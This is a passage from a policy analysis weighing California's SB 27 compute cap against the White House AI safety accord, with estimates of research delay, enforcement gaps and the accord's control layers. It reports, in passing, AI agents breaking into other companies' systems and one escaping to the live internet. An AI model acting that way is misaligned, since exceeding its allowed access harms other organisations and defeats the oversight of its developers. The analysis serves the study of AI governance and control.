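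The restriction could also end suddenly. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in Congress that would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Nobody has formally introduced it. If Congress passed it after SB 27 had been in force for some months, companies could immediately move their chips back to research and recover part of the lost time. The override would also extend beyond the dates most forecasts give for takeoff. Moses adds that a US Department of Justice task force is already targeting Californian AI laws in court.

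### Verification and penalties

Companies would have to obey the cap from April 2027, but independent verification of their visibility reports would not start until 1 October 2028. The regulator would also have no power to audit them during those 18 months. By the forecasters' dates, full automation of AI research would probably arrive well before anyone outside the companies checked any of their compute figures.

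Companies might still comply, because their staff could report a large hidden research programme and the attorney general, Rob Bonta, has shown some willingness to act. Bonta, who sponsors the bill, sued OpenAI in November for allegedly failing to secure and monitor the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems.

AB 1, a companion bill from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, could help verify the cap. Newsweek reports that it would place state-assigned evaluators with large frontier developers and let the Office of Emergency Services suspend a model's training, use or release in an emergency. If both bills passed and the evaluators could see the chip logs, they could check the cap long before October 2028. But AB 1 is mainly about severe risks, so its text would have to give the evaluators that task.

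The penalties in SB 27 are court orders and fines, and only the attorney general can seek them. For each day of each violation, a fine could reach $1 million or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, but the bill also leaves that percentage blank. At $1 million a day, a company that hid 5 per cent of its compute for six months would owe about $183 million, less than half of the $445 million gain estimated earlier for a company with Anthropic's compute bill. If the percentage were set at 0.1, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would owe about $9 billion for the same breach, and even a 5 per cent chance of having to pay would deter it. Legislators could therefore make the fine large enough by filling in a small percentage, but they would still need someone to detect the breach.

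Lifland and colleagues also find the definition of the waiting period somewhat vague, and a court may need more detail to enforce it. For example, a company and the attorney general might disagree about when a model's advice to a researcher "materially" improves a training method.

### Would developers have slowed down anyway?

There is little reason to think companies would slow down this much without the law. Anthropic has postponed one training run and started a short wait, and OpenAI has paused some training after accidents, but no frontier company has announced anything like a 15 or 30 per cent cap. According to White, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler said at the bill's launch that companies don't follow even basic safety practices because they won't risk falling behind. Adler was there to support the bill, but his account fits what the companies have done so far. If legislators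 set the cap well below current shares, the law would cause nearly all of the slowdown.

Safety researchers could use much of the added time because it would fall in the months before full automation, when they already have capable models to study. The waiting period also lets them run each new model for safety and security work. But the bill itself does not reserve compute for them. In Gan's comparison, a pause helped far more when the freed compute went to safety research than when it went to customers. The Office of Emergency Services could set a minimum for safety compute from July 2027. That power may matter as much as the cap, though it has received much less attention.

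### Objections to the bill

Opponents of rules for large AI companies often call the rules regulatory capture, meaning that they protect the companies they were supposed to restrain. Mowshowitz expects this objection to SB 27 and answers that its real restrictions fall only on frontier developers, which would be at a disadvantage. He is right about companies below the threshold, but among the covered companies a percentage cap favours the largest. At 15 per cent, a company with 3 million chips could use 450,000 of them for research, while a company with 1 million could use only 150,000. A company could raise its limit by adding chips, but it would need almost six for other uses for each one it added to research, which Google can manage more easily than a smaller rival.

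The pseudonymous commentator Roon likes AB 1 and some parts of SB 27, but worries about fractional compute caps. A fixed cap, the same for every company, would avoid giving larger companies a larger allowance and would tighten as companies grew. But officials would have to revise it more often and defend a particular number of chips in court.

Another objection is that a state office has never tried to control the speed of an industry and may do it badly. Mowshowitz writes that he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, because he would have expected poor or overly aggressive implementation. He says he supports it now only because self-improving AI could be less than a year away. If takeoff is instead five years off, California has time to test the reports and auditors first, and the case for an immediate cap is weaker.

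People who want a single national law object to any state bill of this kind. A federal cap would be harder to escape by moving and harder for a court to strike down. The federal draft described by Newsweek would block state rules for three years, so its supporters should say how much delay it would produce in place of those rules. According to Focal News, Bonta told reporters that he did not expect Congress to act soon.

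SB 27 also shows most of the signs that a small measure can become a stricter one. The emergency office could tighten the limits every quarter without another vote, the state would collect comparable compute figures every month, and a later federal law could copy the definitions. If passing SB 27 raised the chance of a separate one-year federal delay by 10 percentage points, that would add about five weeks of expected delay, almost as much as the cap itself adds in the middle estimate. Passage could also have the opposite effect by encouraging companies to lobby for the federal override.

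### What the White House accord asks for

President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for all AI. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

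- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these

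The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. According to a December Reuters report, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they are to form the internal teams and hire the outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

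### What the accord limits

The four layers use some staff time, but none of them reduces a company's chips, data or AI labour. If a company moved 2 per cent of its researchers from capability work to the new controls, capability work would slow by about 1.1 per cent, or four days over a year, according to the formula Tadepalli uses, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55. Hiring new people instead would remove most of that effect.

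The requirement to fix problems could cause more delay. OpenAI's wider halt in September, after an agent reached the live internet, delayed the company by at most about six days. If better controls revealed one more problem of that size each year, the company that found it might lose another six days. Its rivals would carry on, so the worldwide delay would be shorter. The requirement limits research only in the way any safeguard does, and any delay depends on companies choosing to stop during repairs, because the accord asks them to remedy what they find but lets them decide whether to keep training in the meantime.

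The standards due in January could change this assessment. They would affect research directly if they required a company to stop a training run whenever a model escapes its test environment, and to restart only after the outside auditor agrees, but not if they only required a documented procedure for such escapes. Anyone assessing the accord in February should check whether the standards require a stop and name a person outside the company who decides when work resumes.

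### What would have happened without it

Much of what the accord asks for already existed or was planned. OpenAI had a board committee overseeing its safety decisions, and Amodei had promised earlier in September to admit outside evaluators to Anthropic. OpenAI named its embedded assessors after signing the accord, but its agents had broken into other companies' systems that summer, so the accord may have had little to do with the decision.

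The accord is more likely to have changed practice at the other four companies. If Meta, xAI or Google hires an auditor in December with wider access than it has given anyone before, the accord is probably part of the reason. Nvidia mainly sells chips, so new controls there would have little effect on frontier AI development.

By January anyone can ask each company who its auditor is, but it will take longer to learn whether that auditor can see unreleased models, publish findings and report to anyone with the power to act. The companies choose and pay their auditors, and the accord sets no penalty for ignoring them. The accord resembles Responsible Care in its early years, but improves on it by having outsiders check the work.

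### What the accord could make possible

The signatories left open the possibility of eventually turning the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls this reference to legislation vague. Basu also reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated it as a success already achieved, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

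Both readings describe a possible indirect effect. If the accord raises the chance of a later one-year delay by 3 percentage points, it adds about 11 days on average. If it persuades Congress that the problem is under control and lowers that chance by 3 points, it removes about 11 days. The direct effects add at most about ten days a year, so the total ranges from a loss of 11 days to a gain of three weeks, with zero as a reasonable central estimate.

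The accord could help pacing most by supplying auditors for SB 27. Auditors hired in December would have three months to learn a company's systems before the bill's cap started, and could check its compute reports during the 18 months in which the state cannot. In the example with two kinds of chip, a proper check would restore about four months of delay. But the accord covers safety controls, and has no clause about auditors examining how a company divides its compute. The minimum standards could add that task at little cost. The administration seems unlikely to want this, because Trump promised on the day of the signing not to "stifle" the technology.

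### The two assessments side by side

The SB 27 column is based on the assumption that, without SB 27, AI research would be fully automated in September 2027. The confidence levels are judgements about how likely each entry is to hold up under better evidence.

| Check | SB 27 | Confidence | White House accord | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which time it adds | Months just before full automation, with new models available for safety work | Medium | Almost none, though some safety work may improve | High |
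| What it limits | Research compute and AI labour, except on models below 10^25 operations | High | Some staff time | High |
| Delay before losses | None, 5 to 6 weeks, or about a year | Low | 0 to 10 days a year | Medium |
| What leaks away | Up to half of the high estimate if Chinese developers can continue unaided, and more through outsourcing | Low | Little to lose | High |
| Verification and enforcement | No independent check until October 2028, and a fine with a blank percentage | High | Auditors chosen by the companies, and no penalties | High |
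| Change from what developers would have done | Large if the cap is well below 60 per cent | Medium | Small at OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps larger at Meta, xAI and Google | Medium |
| What the signal could lead to | Stricter limits every quarter and a model for federal law, or a federal override | Low | Trained auditors and a later law, or a reason not to pass one | Low |
| Net delay | 0 to 12 months, with a middle estimate of 6 weeks | Low | Minus 11 days to plus 3 weeks, with a middle estimate of zero | Medium |
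| What would change the result most | The start date, then the size of the cap | Medium | A January standard that requires training to stop | Medium |
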